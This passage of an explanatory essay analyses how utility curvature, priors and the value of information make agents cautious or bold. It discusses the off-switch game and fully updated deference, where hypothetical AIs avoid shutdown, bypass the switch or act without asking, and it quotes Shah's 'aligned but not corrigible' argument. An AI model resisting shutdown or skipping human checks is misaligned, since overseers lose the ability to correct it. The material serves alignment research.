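If the bank knows that ρ is 0.5, the best x is 0.8. If ρ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, its mean is still 0.5, but the average of ρ² rises from 0.25 to 0.5, and the best x rises to 1.33. A larger action makes the result more predictable because ρ multiplies the inflation that the bank leaves alone. In Brainard's problem, a smaller action has this effect because the uncertain quantity multiplies the action itself.

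*Uncertainty About the Persistence of Inflation* (2023) traces the finding to work by Roger Craine in 1979 and lists several later models that confirm it. It also cites a 2008 remark by Ben Bernanke, then chair of the US Federal Reserve, that the cautious response suggested by Brainard's analysis is not always appropriate.

The effect can be modest but noticeable in practice. In *Monetary Policy with Uncertain Inflation Persistence*, Brandao-Marques, Meeks and Nguyen (2024) studied the European Central Bank in early 2023. Their baseline forecast had its policy rate peaking at 3.7 per cent, and allowing for uncertain persistence supported a peak up to 0.6 points higher. They used a rule that guards against the worst case, so this is not a test of Bayesian averaging. Their reasoning still rests on the loss function, because they judged that underestimating persistence does more harm than overestimating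 it.

Expected utility therefore only sometimes recommends doing less when unsure. A designer who added an impact penalty to discourage large actions would have pushed the central bank in the wrong direction.

### Curvature as a pessimism penalty

In some cases the link between a curved utility function and explicit pessimism is exact. Let the agent's utility for a payoff X be −e^(−kX), where a larger k means more curvature and more aversion to risk. *Data-driven nonlinear expectations for statistical uncertainty in decisions* (2016) calls k a risk-aversion parameter and relates this kind of utility to KL divergence, the basis of the KL penalty. Write P for the agent's beliefs and Q for any other distribution over payoffs. The sure payoff that the agent would accept in place of the gamble is

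−(1/k) · log E_P[e^(−kX)] = the minimum over Q of { E_Q[X] + (1/k) · KL(Q‖P) }.

The left-hand side is what an agent with exponential utility maximizes. On the right-hand side, an imaginary opponent replaces the agent's beliefs with the distribution that minimizes the average payoff plus a penalty of 1/k for each unit of divergence from those beliefs. When k is small, the penalty is so large that the opponent hardly changes the beliefs, and the changes grow as k increases.

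The proof takes a few lines.

1. For any Q, E_P[e^(−kX)] equals E_Q[e^(−kX) · P/Q], since this only reweights the same average.
2. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithm, so log E_P[e^(−kX)] ≥ −k·E_Q[X] − KL(Q‖P).
3. Multiplying by −1/k reverses the inequality, so the left-hand side of the identity is at most E_Q[X] + (1/k)·KL(Q‖P), whichever Q the opponent picks.
4. The two are equal when Q is proportional to P·e^(−kX), which is the agent's own belief with extra weight on bad payoffs.

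Take the database agent after two passed trials. It gives the new script a 90 per cent chance of being worth 14 and a 10 per cent chance of being worth −16, while the old script is worth 10. With linear utility it switched to the new script. With exponential utility, its choice depends on k:

| k | Chance of a fault in the opponent's distribution | Value of the new script to the agent | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
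| 0 (linear) | 0.10 | 11.0 | new script |
| 0.01 | 0.13 | 10.6 | new script |
| 0.05 | 0.33 | 8.0 | old script |
| 0.1 | 0.69 | 3.3 | old script |

The switch happens at about k = 0.021. At k = 0.1, the agent chooses as though a fault were almost seven times as likely as it believes.

When payoffs follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the value works out exactly as

μ − (k/2)·σ².

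This is a penalty on uncertainty with weight k/2, and it closely resembles the pessimistic bound. In the previous section, an agent with linear utility picked option C over the safer option A for an expected gain of 0.02. C has a posterior variance of 0.8 and A has 0.2, so any k above about 0.07 reverses that choice.

The sign of k also matters. *Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control* (2025) uses the same identity for control problems and notes that the attitude to risk depends on whether one minimizes or maximizes over the alternative distributions. The agent avoids risk when the distribution is chosen to hurt it and seeks risk when the distribution is chosen to help it.

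*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) reports a theorem by Kupper and Schachermayer that narrows the choice of formula but leaves the value of k open. The theorem concerns measures of risk that depend only on the probabilities of the payoffs. It requires that judging a risk in stages always give the same result as judging it all at once, which an agent that plans over many steps would want. Apart from the plain average, the only relevant measure that meets this requirement is the one in the identity above.

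The parameter k can describe either the agent's taste or its distrust of its own beliefs, and the two readings lead to different behaviour as data come in. If k describes taste, it stays the same however much the agent learns. The variance in the formula then includes luck that no amount of data could remove, so the agent marks down a thoroughly tested but erratic option as much as an untested one with the same overall variance. If k describes distrust, it should fall as evidence accumulates. Barlevy describes economists who use the KL penalty in this sense, and he writes that the penalty parameter is "not tied down by theory". He mentions one way to choose it, which is to make the policymaker ignore any model that historical data would easily reject. Caution would then depend on evidence, but an agent that maximized a fixed utility function could not adjust k in this way.

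### A cost function that makes a robot both bold and careful

A bend in the opposite direction makes an agent seek uncertainty. *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control* (2015) describes PILCO, a system that learns to control machines from very little practice. PILCO builds a probabilistic model of how the machine moves, uses it to predict a whole distribution of future positions, and looks for the controller with the lowest expected cost. The cost of being a distance d from the target is

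1 − e^(−d²/(2w²)),

where w is a width that the designer sets. Close to the target, the cost rises like a square. Further out it flattens, so being very far away is hardly worse than being fairly far away.

Averaging this cost over an uncertain position gives opposite preferences at different distances. Let w be 1, and compare a position that PILCO predicts with an SD of 0.5 with one that it predicts with an SD of 2:

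| Predicted distance from the target | Expected cost with SD 0.5 | Expected cost with SD 2 | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 0.55 | more certain |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | more certain |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.82 | less certain |

At a distance of 3, the precise prediction almost guarantees a near-maximal cost, while the vague one leaves some chance of landing near the target. At a distance of 0, vagueness can only raise the expected cost. For small uncertainties, the preference switches at a distance of w, where the cost curve stops bending upwards and starts bending downwards. If w were 4 instead of 1, the controller would prefer the more certain position even at a distance of 3, because its expected cost would be 0.25, compared with 0.29 for the less certain one.

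In one of PILCO's tasks, a cart has to swing up a hanging pendulum and balance it. The pendulum is half a metre long, so its tip starts a metre from its target, and the designers set w to 0.25 metres. The controller therefore starts four widths away and favours plans whose results it cannot predict. As a result, it explores, even though it only minimizes its expected cost and does not plan to gather information. Once the pendulum is nearly upright, the controller sticks to movements it can predict.

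PILCO avoids the usual quadratic cost because that cost depends mostly on the worst deviation along a predicted path. Early in learning, the predictions are so uncertain that this gives the controller little useful guidance. A quadratic cost would also rule out this kind of exploration because, as with the heating controller, uncertainty about the position adds to the expected cost at any distance from the target.

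PILCO also gives good evidence for the first half of the claim, that an agent should average over its uncertainty. In simulation, the full version had a success rate of about 95 per cent on the pendulum task, while a version that used only the model's best guess never learned it. PILCO's designers explain that a best guess made far from any data is essentially arbitrary, so the predicted paths went nowhere near the target and gave no information about how to improve the controller. PILCO can test its controller on the machine and then correct its model, so the result does not show how averaging would perform for an agent that learns only from a fixed log.

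The flattening cost also has a drawback. An agent that is doing badly by its own measure has little left to lose, so it will take gambles that it would refuse if it were doing well. The agent in *Golden Handcuffs* is in the opposite position, with little left to gain. In both designs, the agent's attitude to the unknown follows from the limits the designers put on reward or cost and from how close the agent is to them.

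### What a catastrophe is worth

For the decisions that matter most, the curvature of the utility function often amounts to how much utility the agent loses in the worst outcome. Suppose an action brings a sure gain of 1 unit of utility and has a probability of 0.0005 of causing a catastrophe. If the loss from the catastrophe is 1,000, the expected utility is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the agent acts. If the loss is 10,000, the expected utility is 1 − 5 = −4, and the agent refrains. The agent's choice changes when the loss passes 2,000.

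The size of the loss also determines how much evidence the agent needs before it acts. Suppose the agent initially considers every failure rate equally likely and can test the action in a simulator. After n safe runs, it estimates a 1/(n + 2) chance that the next run will fail. It will act after about 1,000 safe runs if the loss is 1,000, and after about 10,000 if the loss is 10,000.

A defender of the claim can reply that such a number is a value judgment, not a free parameter. The 10,000 measures how bad the catastrophe is compared with the gain, which any sensible agent needs to know. People who disagree about the figure disagree about what matters, and a designer should not hide that disagreement inside a penalty weight.

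This strong reply suggests a test. If a number represents a value, it should lead to sensible choices in decisions other than the one it was picked for.

The curvature of a utility function gives a poor account of caution about ordinary gains and losses. In *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, Rabin (2000) proved that, for any concave utility function, even slight caution about modest stakes implies absurd caution about large ones. Rabin considers a person who, at every level of wealth, turns down an even chance of losing 10 or gaining 11, and works out how much one extra unit is worth to them as their wealth changes.

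1. Because the function bends downwards, the gain of 11 adds at least 11 times the worth of an extra unit at the top of the bet's range. The loss of 10 costs at most 10 times the worth of a unit at the bottom of the range.
2. The person refuses the bet, so the gain cannot add more than the loss costs. An extra unit at the top is therefore worth at most 10/11 of what it is worth at the bottom, which is 21 units lower.
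3. This holds at every level of wealth, so the worth of a unit falls by at least that factor with every 21 units gained. Adding up the shrinking series shows that even an unlimited gain is worth no more than 231 units at today's rate.
4. Going down, the worth of a unit rises by at least a tenth with every 21 units lost. A loss of 168 units, which is eight such steps, therefore costs at least 240 units at today's rate.

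So this person must also refuse an even chance of losing 168 or gaining any sum, even a billion. But almost no one who refuses the small bet would refuse the large one.

The same problem affects the agent with exponential utility. The database agent preferred the old script once k passed 0.021. At that k, it would also turn down an even chance of losing 34 units or gaining any amount, because a loss of that size more than doubles e^(−kX) and no gain can reduce it below zero. If a designer picked k to get sensible behaviour with scripts, k would not represent anybody's values.

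Choosing k to suit large stakes makes the agent almost indifferent to risk in everyday matters. Suppose the designer wants the agent to be exactly indifferent between accepting and refusing an even chance of losing 10,000 or gaining 20,000. This requires a k of about 0.00005. The agent then values the small bet, which has an average payoff of 0.5, at about 0.497. No single value of k gives both noticeable caution over small stakes and reasonable behaviour over large ones.

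Rabin's argument applies to utility that depends on total wealth, and one can escape it by measuring gains and losses from a reference point instead. If losses count double, a person refuses an even chance of losing 10 or gaining 11 but accepts an even chance of losing 1,000 or gaining 2,100. This is a natural fix for a software agent, whose designer can define utility over anything, but the designer must then also choose the reference point and the extra weight on losses. Giving up expected utility does not easily avoid the problem, since *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories* (Safra and Segal, 2008) shows that similar arguments apply to general alternatives.

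The catastrophe figure works better because it describes one distinct outcome and isn't meant to explain caution about small losses. The company with the database can check the figure against its other decisions. If the company pays 5 units a year for a backup that removes a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of losing all its records, it values the records at 5,000 or more, so a figure of 1,000 is too low. With enough such decisions, the figure is close to a measurement.

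No such decisions exist for a catastrophe that nobody has faced or paid to prevent, and careful people could put the loss at 1,000 or 10,000. Only the product of the loss and its probability affects the choice, so a tenfold error in the loss distorts the choice as much as a tenfold error in the probability. A designer may also be tempted to raise the loss during testing until the agent stops doing something alarming. The loss is then a tuning parameter like λ, and the agent will also refuse other useful actions whose risks the company would have accepted.

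## Caution that comes from expecting to learn

An agent with linear utility has no aversion to risk, but it may still hold back if it expects to learn something useful before acting. In the earlier example of the database agent, deleting the old archive at once had an expected utility of 0.2, and asking a person who tosses a coin had an expected utility of only 0.1. Suppose the agent can instead ask someone who knows whether the archive is worthless. Nine times out of ten it is, and the agent deletes it and gains 1. Otherwise the agent keeps it and gains nothing, so asking has an expected utility of 0.9. The improvement of 0.7 over deleting at once is the value of information, meaning the gain in expected utility from learning something before acting.

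The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never has negative value to an agent that maximizes expected utility and is certain to update by Bayes' rule. Whatever the agent learns, it can still choose the action that looked best beforehand, so its best choice after learning is at least as good as that action in every case, and therefore on average.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this reasoning to study whether a robot would let a human switch it off. Their game goes as follows.

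1. The robot is considering an action whose utility to the human is U. The robot wants to maximize the human's utility but does not know U, and it has a probability distribution over the possible values.
2. The robot can act at once, which yields U. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can announce the action and wait.
3. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead, which yields U, or switches it off, which yields 0.

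The human knows U. A rational human allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting is worth the average of U with every negative value replaced by 0. This is never less than 0 or the average of U itself. The robot therefore never loses by waiting, and it strictly gains if it thinks U could be either positive or negative.

If the robot's belief about U is normal with mean μ and SD σ, waiting for a rational human is worth

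μ·Φ(μ/σ) + σ·φ(μ/σ),

where φ is the standard bell curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of a point. With a mean of 1, acting at once is always worth 1. The last two columns of the table concern a human who makes the wrong decision 10 per cent of the time:

| SD of the robot's belief | Deferring to a rational human | Deferring to a human who errs 10% of the time | Choice with the human who errs |
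|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.90 | act |
| 1 | 1.08 | 0.97 | act |
| 3 | 1.76 | 1.51 | defer |

The robot becomes more willing to defer as its uncertainty grows, without anyone setting a weight on deference. With a 10 per cent error rate, it switches from acting to deferring when the SD reaches about 1.16.

The figures for the human who errs come from splitting the mean of 1 into two parts. At an SD of 1, the cases where U is positive add 1.083 to the average, and the cases where it is negative subtract 0.083. A rational human keeps the first part and avoids the second. A human who errs a tenth of the time keeps 90 per cent of the first and suffers 10 per cent of the second, which gives 0.975 − 0.008, or about 0.97. By the same arithmetic, the robot tolerates an error rate of up to 7 per cent at an SD of 1 and up to 30 per cent at an SD of 3.

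At an SD of 1, almost all of the loss comes from the human stopping good actions, which lowers the value of deferring by 0.108, while letting bad ones through lowers it by 0.008. If the human never stopped a good action but approved a tenth of the bad ones, deferring would be worth about 1.075, and the robot would still defer. So approving too readily does not lead the robot to bypass the human, but refusing too often may. This is a problem for anyone who wants human overseers to err on the side of refusing.

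Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled mistakes a little differently, with a human who rarely errs when the stakes are large. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. For normal beliefs and any pattern of human decisions, they derived the gain from deferring as

σ² × (how steeply the human's chance of approving rises with U, on average) − |μ| × (the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess).

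The first term is what the robot gains by listening to someone whose decisions track U. The second is what it would lose if the switch went off at random. For a human who errs 10 per cent of the time, the two terms are 0.194 and 0.227 at an SD of 1, so the robot does worse by deferring. At an SD of 3 they are 0.91 and 0.40, so it does better by deferring.

The robot's beliefs don't have to be normally distributed either. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) showed that, for any distribution, the robot's best choice depends on only five numbers: the chance that the action is good, the average gain if it is good, the average loss if it is bad, and how often the human decides correctly when it is good and when it is bad.

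All of this assumes that asking carries no penalty. If asking reduces the payoff by c, the robot asks a rational human only when the losses it expects to avoid exceed c. With a mean of 1 and a penalty of 0.1, the robot's SD has to exceed about 1.07 before it asks, and with a penalty of 0.5, about 2.3. The value of asking falls very quickly as the robot becomes more confident. If the robot expects the action to be worth 3, with an SD of 1, asking gains it 0.0004, and almost any inconvenience to the human outweighs that. Garber, Subramani and colleagues, in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, credit Freedman and Gleave with showing in 2022 that the game's main results require feedback to carry no penalty.

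The loss from interrupting someone can in principle be measured, so a defender of the claim that no tuning parameter is needed can accept it as one more fact about the world. The robot's SD is harder to treat this way, because a designer who wanted more deference could make the robot less sure than its evidence warrants, which would turn the SD into a tuning parameter. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried this and found that the robot was most useful when its SD matched the correct Bayesian posterior. Inflating the SD made the robot more deferential but less useful, and the loss grew with the number of actions the robot had to choose from.

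### Why uncertainty is not enough

Uncertainty alone does not explain the robot's caution in these results, as Michael Cohen, a researcher on AI safety, pointed out in his 2019 post *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain*. An uncertain agent that expects to learn nothing more just acts on its average objective. Cohen suggests replacing uncertainty with expected information gain, which is the agent's own forecast of how far its beliefs will move, measured as the KL divergence of its beliefs some steps from now from its current beliefs.

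Cohen believes that, for an agent following its own plan, the expected information gains add up to a finite total over all time, so they must shrink towards zero. He added that the agent would need to understand the true utility function well by the time they do.

An agent can expect to learn a lot that makes no difference to its choice, so even expected information gain is not quite the right quantity. In the archive example, the answer to the agent's question carries about 0.47 bits of information and is worth 0.7. If the archive were instead equally likely to be worth 0 or 0.5, the answer would carry 1 bit, but the agent would delete the archive either way, so it would not ask. The benefit of learning also has to depend on waiting. If the agent could delete the archive, hear the answer afterwards and restore the files with no loss of utility, it would delete first.

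### When there is nothing left to learn

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the robot's only source of information in their game is the human who can switch it off. With another source, the robot might disable the off switch, learn what it needs and then decide whether to act. *The Veto Variable* (2026) therefore lists the robot's access to information as a third condition for deference, alongside well-calibrated uncertainty and a human whose decisions are informative.

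Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment, develops this into a general objection. Its example has an AI that considers three utility functions equally likely to be the true one. It starts to optimize the first, sees its programmers walking towards the shutdown button, and concludes that the first was wrong. Suppose that it now has these options, with made-up scores under whichever function is true:

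- It optimizes a compromise between the two remaining functions, which scores 40.
- It shuts down and lets the humans pursue their own goals, which scores 60.
- It avoids shutdown, studies the humans until it knows which function is right, and then optimizes that one, which scores 90.

If the AI had only the first two options, it would let the humans shut it down, even though it is a better optimizer than they are. The third option removes its reason to do so. An AI that can foresee its own later learning will also prefer the third option now, so it may resist shutdown while it is still uncertain.

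An AI that believes it cannot learn the true function by watching people would also learn nothing from their decision to press the button, so it would have no reason to defer. Arbital adds that the AI has the same incentive to resist changes to its prior as it would to resist changes to a fixed utility function.

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) presents this as a dispute between MIRI, the organization of the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley. The post's example is an AI that intends to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour and is uncertain only about the colour. The problem is the set of possibilities the AI started with, so the example is about how an agent with wrong models behaves.

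Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied to the objection in the comments under Cohen's post. He argued that if the AI's prior includes the true utility function and the AI interprets the evidence correctly, then an AI that has learned all it can and prevents people from shutting it down is doing what is best for them. In Shah's words, it would be "aligned but not corrigible". (An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or turn it off.) Shah doubts that anyone can guarantee such a prior or a correct interpretation of the evidence, and he regards those as the real difficulties. He also thinks Cohen's requirement need not be very strict, since a household robot doesn't have to find the optimal cleaning schedule as long as it cleans fairly regularly.

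Shah's reply is right about the ideal case, as Arbital concedes. If the prior reliably led to the right values, designers could tell the AI a few true facts, such as that the world is fragile and that waiting a month would help, and the AI would be cautious while it learned. But people want an off switch mostly in case the prior is wrong, and in that case the AI will let people switch it off only as long as it expects to learn from them.

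Another approach does not rely on uncertainty for shutdown. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) adds a shutdown command to the game and treats it as an emergency stop, whose utility does not depend on the task. The agent then obeys because of its utility function, and a designer has to decide how obeying the command ranks against everything else.

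### Relaxing the assumptions

The philosopher Sven Neth thinks the off-switch result is fragile even when the agent still has a lot to learn. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) relaxes three assumptions behind the result.

- The robot maximizes expected utility. Some theories of choice let an agent give extra weight to its worst outcomes, or let it refuse to commit to precise probabilities. Such agents sometimes reject free information, because they weigh heavily the chance that it will mislead them. So a designer who adds explicit pessimism to make a robot careful may also remove its reason to consult anyone.
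- The robot is certain that it will update by Bayes' rule. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, so a real agent can only approximate it. A sufficiently self-aware agent would know this. If it gives any probability at all to updating wrongly, there are situations in which maximizing expected utility requires it to turn down free information.
- The robot learns what the human actually wants. A real robot may mishear, and people may lie or deceive themselves.

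Neth illustrates the last point with an example adapted from Russell. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks that her utility from the booking is equally likely to be anything between −10 and 90, so booking is worth 40. If Alice's answer is reliable, there is a 90 per cent chance that she approves, with an average utility of 45, and asking is worth 40.5. Now let her answer be misleading with probability ε. Asking is worth

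0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε,

which falls below 40 once ε passes about 1.2 per cent. Above that rate, Rob books without asking.

This is consistent with Good's theorem, because a robot that defers must do what Alice says, whereas Good's agent may hear the evidence and then do as it likes. With ε at 2 per cent, Rob would still be willing to hear the answer but would not act on it. After a "no", Rob would still see a 16 per cent chance that Alice wanted the hotel. Since she would gain much more from the booking if she wanted it than she would lose if she did not, booking would still be worth about 2.8.

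An error rate of 1.2 per cent may sound too pessimistic for a simple question, but the limit is lower for a more confident robot. If Rob thinks that Alice's utility lies between −1 and 99, an error rate of 1 in 10,000 is enough for Rob to act without asking her.

Anyone who trusts Rob's prior will say that Rob is right not to ask. Neth accepts this but replies that the same reasoning can look terrible if the prior is strange. Neth imagines a robot that is confident in a plan that would stop climate change but permanently turn the sky orange, and that goes ahead without asking. The off-switch game appealed to designers because the robot would always check, so they seemed not to need to write down the correct reward function. Once signals can mislead, whether the robot checks depends on its prior over human preferences, which is presumably just as hard to get right.

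Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assumed that the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber and colleagues drop this assumption in a version where each side sees only part of the situation. In their File Deletion Game, the human's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the human knows which. The AI has written some code to delete files, and only the AI knows whether the code suits the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code pays:

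| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the human should approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, and the average payoff is 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. So an AI that serves a perfectly rational human sometimes bypasses the switch.

The AI is still sensibly cautious here, since it asks about the code that could crash the computer and skips the question when the worst outcome is a loss of 1. But it doesn't ask more just because the human knows more. Garber and colleagues describe a variant with three versions of the operating system in which the human at first sees only the first digit of the version number, and the AI always asks. When the human sees the whole number, the AI asks about only one of its two types of code, and the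 average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33. Letting the AI send limited messages can also make it defer less often. Designers can't assume that giving the overseer better information leads to more oversight, though the AI can always defer at no loss if it knows nothing relevant that the human doesn't.

### Taking risks in order to learn

In the examples so far, the agent learns by waiting. If it can learn only by acting, the value of information makes it bolder.

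After the new script passed one trial, the database agent gave it a 75 per cent chance of being sound but kept the old one, which was worth 3.5 more on average. Suppose that one live run would show whether the new script is sound. Trying it loses 3.5 on average, but if it is sound, the agent gains 4 on every later job. The average gain is therefore 3 per later job, so the agent tries the script if it has at least two more jobs ahead. If it could learn the same thing from a copy of the database, it would run the script there instead of on the live records.

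How far ahead the agent looks therefore affects its caution. An agent that gives the script an even chance of being sound tries it if it has seven or more jobs in all. Sometimes the task determines the number of jobs, but in many learning systems the designer sets a discount factor, which determines how much later rewards count. A higher discount factor makes the agent more willing to experiment. This effect depends on the agent being able to recover from a faulty script. If a faulty script would end its work for good, the agent with even odds would keep the old script however many jobs lay ahead.

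In the early 1960s, the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum coined the term "dual control" for problems in which a controller's actions both steer a system and reveal how it works. In the best solution, the controller tends to act gently because the effects of its actions are uncertain, as in Brainard's problem, but also to act more strongly because larger actions reveal more about the system. Control engineers now call these tendencies caution and probing.

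The policymaker from Brainard's problem shows both. With a target of 10 and a strength of either 0.5 or 1.5, the best single action under squared loss was 8. Now suppose the outcome also includes random noise with an SD of 8, and the policymaker sees the first outcome before choosing one action to repeat for some number of later periods with the same target. The expected outcomes under the two strengths differ by the size of the first action, so a larger first action makes it easier to tell which strength is correct.

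| Situation | Best first action |
|---|---|
| No later periods | 8 |
| One later period | 8.2 |
| Ten later periods | 11 |
| Strength known to be 1 | 10 |

With ten periods left, probing more than cancels the caution, and the uncertain policymaker acts more strongly than one who is certain. The policymaker has the same beliefs and loss function in the first three rows. Similarly, the agent in Ni and colleagues' two-armed bandit tries the lever missing from its logged data because it can benefit from what it learns, and trained agents without a pessimism penalty may explore unseen actions for the same reason.

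### When the prospect of learning changes present precaution

Some decisions fit neither pattern, because information will arrive whatever the agent does and the agent must decide how much to risk in the meantime. For example, a society that is unsure whether a substance is harmful can expect to learn more from research. One might think that it should use less of the substance until the results are in, or that it should put off making sacrifices until then.

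Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, worked out whether Bayesians would be more cautious if they expected better research. In their model, people consume a possibly toxic substance in two periods. Any damage comes in the second period and is proportional to the amount accumulated by then, including a fraction left over from the first. They compare how much people consume in the first period in two worlds with the same initial beliefs, one of which has better research.

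For utility functions of the form x^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where a larger γ means more curvature, the prospect of better information reduces present consumption if γ is below 1 and raises it if γ is above 1. It has no effect when γ = 1, where utility is logarithmic.

1. Call what people have left for the second period, after the residue of earlier consumption has taken its toll, the reserve w. With this kind of utility, the best second-period plan scales with w, so its expected utility is w^(1−γ) × V(p). Here p stands for people's beliefs after the research, and V(p) is the best expected utility they could get from a reserve of 1.
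2. V(p) is the highest of many averages, one for each possible plan, so better information raises its expected value, as in Good's theorem.
3. An extra unit of reserve is worth (1−γ) × w^(−γ) × V(p), the derivative of the expression in step 1. If γ is below 1, the factor (1−γ) is positive, so better information makes the reserve more valuable, and people consume less now to protect it. If γ is above 1, the factor is negative, and better information makes the reserve less valuable.

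This result comes from two opposing effects of better information. People who will know more later can use their resources better then, so they can worry less about the future and consume more now. But their later choices will also depend on what they learn, which makes their future more variable, and some people save more when the future is more variable. Economists call this tendency prudence and measure it by how strongly marginal utility curves. Gollier and colleagues show that this precautionary effect outweighs the first only if absolute prudence, −v‴/v″, is at least twice absolute risk aversion, −v″/v′. For the functions above, these are (γ+1)/x and γ/x, so the condition again requires γ to be no more than 1. The condition is sufficient when the risk is small or has only two possible outcomes. For utility functions outside a family that includes the power functions, better information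 can either raise or lower current consumption, depending on the risk.

In one numerical example, two damage levels are equally likely at first, and research can shift the odds to at most 70 to 30. Better research cuts first-period consumption from 10 to 4 when γ is 0.5, but raises it when γ is 2.

Irreversibility adds another reason for restraint. If nobody can remove the substance once it has accumulated, people who expect to learn more may want to keep their options open. The economists Arrow and Fisher, and separately Henry, showed in 1974 that this holds even for risk-neutral people. In the example with γ at 0.5, the irreversibility constraint lowers consumption to less than 2. With logarithmic utility, it reduces consumption once the research is informative enough. With γ at 2, it works against the other effect, and consumption falls at some levels of information and rises at others.

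Gollier and Treich (2003), in *Decision-Making under Scientific Uncertainty*, re-examine when classical economic theory supports the precautionary principle, the rule that a lack of scientific certainty should not delay protective measures. The sign of the effect in the earlier model depends on whether γ is above or below 1, and Gollier and colleagues report statistical estimates of γ ranging from 0.1 to 100.

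## How the prior sets caution where data are missing

An agent that expects to learn still has to start from some set of beliefs. In the earlier comparison of options A and B, the prior had an SD of 1. Shrinkage cut A's estimate from 2 to 1.6 and B's from 3 to 0.6, so the agent preferred A, the option it understood better. If the prior's SD is 3 instead, with the same estimates, noise and utility function, A is worth 1.95 and B is worth 2.08, so the agent picks B. The switch happens once the prior's SD passes about 2.7.

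More data on B would make the prior matter less. Suppose the agent measures B repeatedly and the measurements keep averaging 3:

| Measurements of B | Value of B, prior SD of 1 | Value of B, prior SD of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 2.08 |
| 4 | 1.50 | 2.70 |
| 25 | 2.59 | 2.95 |
| 100 | 2.88 | 2.99 |

Data overwhelm the prior only for options the agent has data about. Bayesians often cite this effect to answer worries about the prior, but it doesn't help with the other options, where caution matters most.

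By Bayes' rule, the posterior odds between two hypotheses are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under the other. If two hypotheses agree about everything the agent has observed and differ only about an action it has never tried, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ni, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with a limited log, whose posterior covers many environments that agree on the logged data and differ elsewhere. An action missing from the log is therefore unresolved, not necessarily bad. This is a fair criticism of methods that penalize every such action, but it also means that the log can't determine how cautious the agent should be about an untried action, so that depends on the prior.

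### A lever that nobody has pulled

Suppose an agent has two pulls on a slot machine with two levers. It knows that the first lever pays 1 unit half the time, but nobody has ever pulled the second. The agent's utility is linear, so pulling the first lever twice has an expected value of 1 unit.

The Beta distribution is a convenient prior for an unknown payout rate. Beta(a, b) has a mean of a/(a + b), and Bayes' rule adds 1 to a after each payout and 1 to b after each failure. Beta(1, 1) is the uniform prior, under which every payout rate is equally likely.

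With the uniform prior, the first pull of the new lever is worth 0.5. If it pays, the agent's estimate rises to 2/3 and it pulls the same lever again. If it doesn't, the estimate falls to 1/3 and the agent goes back to the known lever. Trying the new lever first is therefore worth

0.5 + 0.5 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.08,

and the agent tries it.

An agent with a Beta(1, 3) prior starts with the beliefs that an agent with a uniform prior would have after seeing two failures. Its first pull of the new lever has an expected value of 0.25. Even if that pull pays, the estimate rises only to 2/5, so the agent returns to the known lever whatever happens. Trying the new lever first is therefore worth 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75, compared with 1 for pulling the known lever twice, so the agent never tries the new lever and never collects any data on it.

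The width of the prior matters as well as its mean. Beta(10, 10) has the same mean as the uniform prior, 0.5, but it is much narrower, and under it trying the new lever first is worth only 1.01. Here a wider prior makes the agent bolder because there is more to learn.

A longer game weakens the effect of the Beta(1, 3) prior but doesn't remove it. Suppose a single pull revealed the new lever's exact payout rate, which is much more than a real pull reveals. The pull would lose 0.25 units on average, and knowing the rate would add an average of 1/64 of a unit in each later round, so the pull would be worthwhile only if more than 16 rounds remained after it.

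If the new lever in fact pays 90 per cent of the time, the agent with the uniform prior averages 1.76 over the two pulls and the agent with the Beta(1, 3) prior gets 1. If it pays 10 per cent of the time, the first agent averages 0.56 and the second still gets 1. Both agents apply Bayes' rule correctly, maximize expected utility and have the same data.

### A prior that experience never corrects

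Even AIXI, the best-known ideal agent, depends on a choice of prior. Marcus Hutter defined this theoretical agent in 2000. It gives some probability to every environment that a computer program could simulate, with more for those that have shorter programs, and maximizes its expected discounted reward. The length of a program depends on the choice of universal Turing machine, in effect a programming language, so the prior does too.

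For predicting a sequence, this choice makes little difference, because a different machine changes the number of wrong predictions only by a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that nothing similar holds for acting. They constructed what they call a dogmatic prior, which can make AIXI follow any computable policy at all. It works like this, with rewards between 0 and 1:

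1. Take any reasonable universal prior and call its average environment ξ. Choose a policy π and a small number ε, say 0.05.
2. Define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π. The first time the agent deviates, it gets a reward of 0 forever after. Leike and Hutter call this "hell".
3. Build a new prior that gives ν a weight of 1/2 and ξ a weight of ε/2. After rescaling, ν has a probability of 95.2 per cent and ξ has 4.8 per cent.
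4. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ assign the same probability to everything it sees, so these percentages never change.
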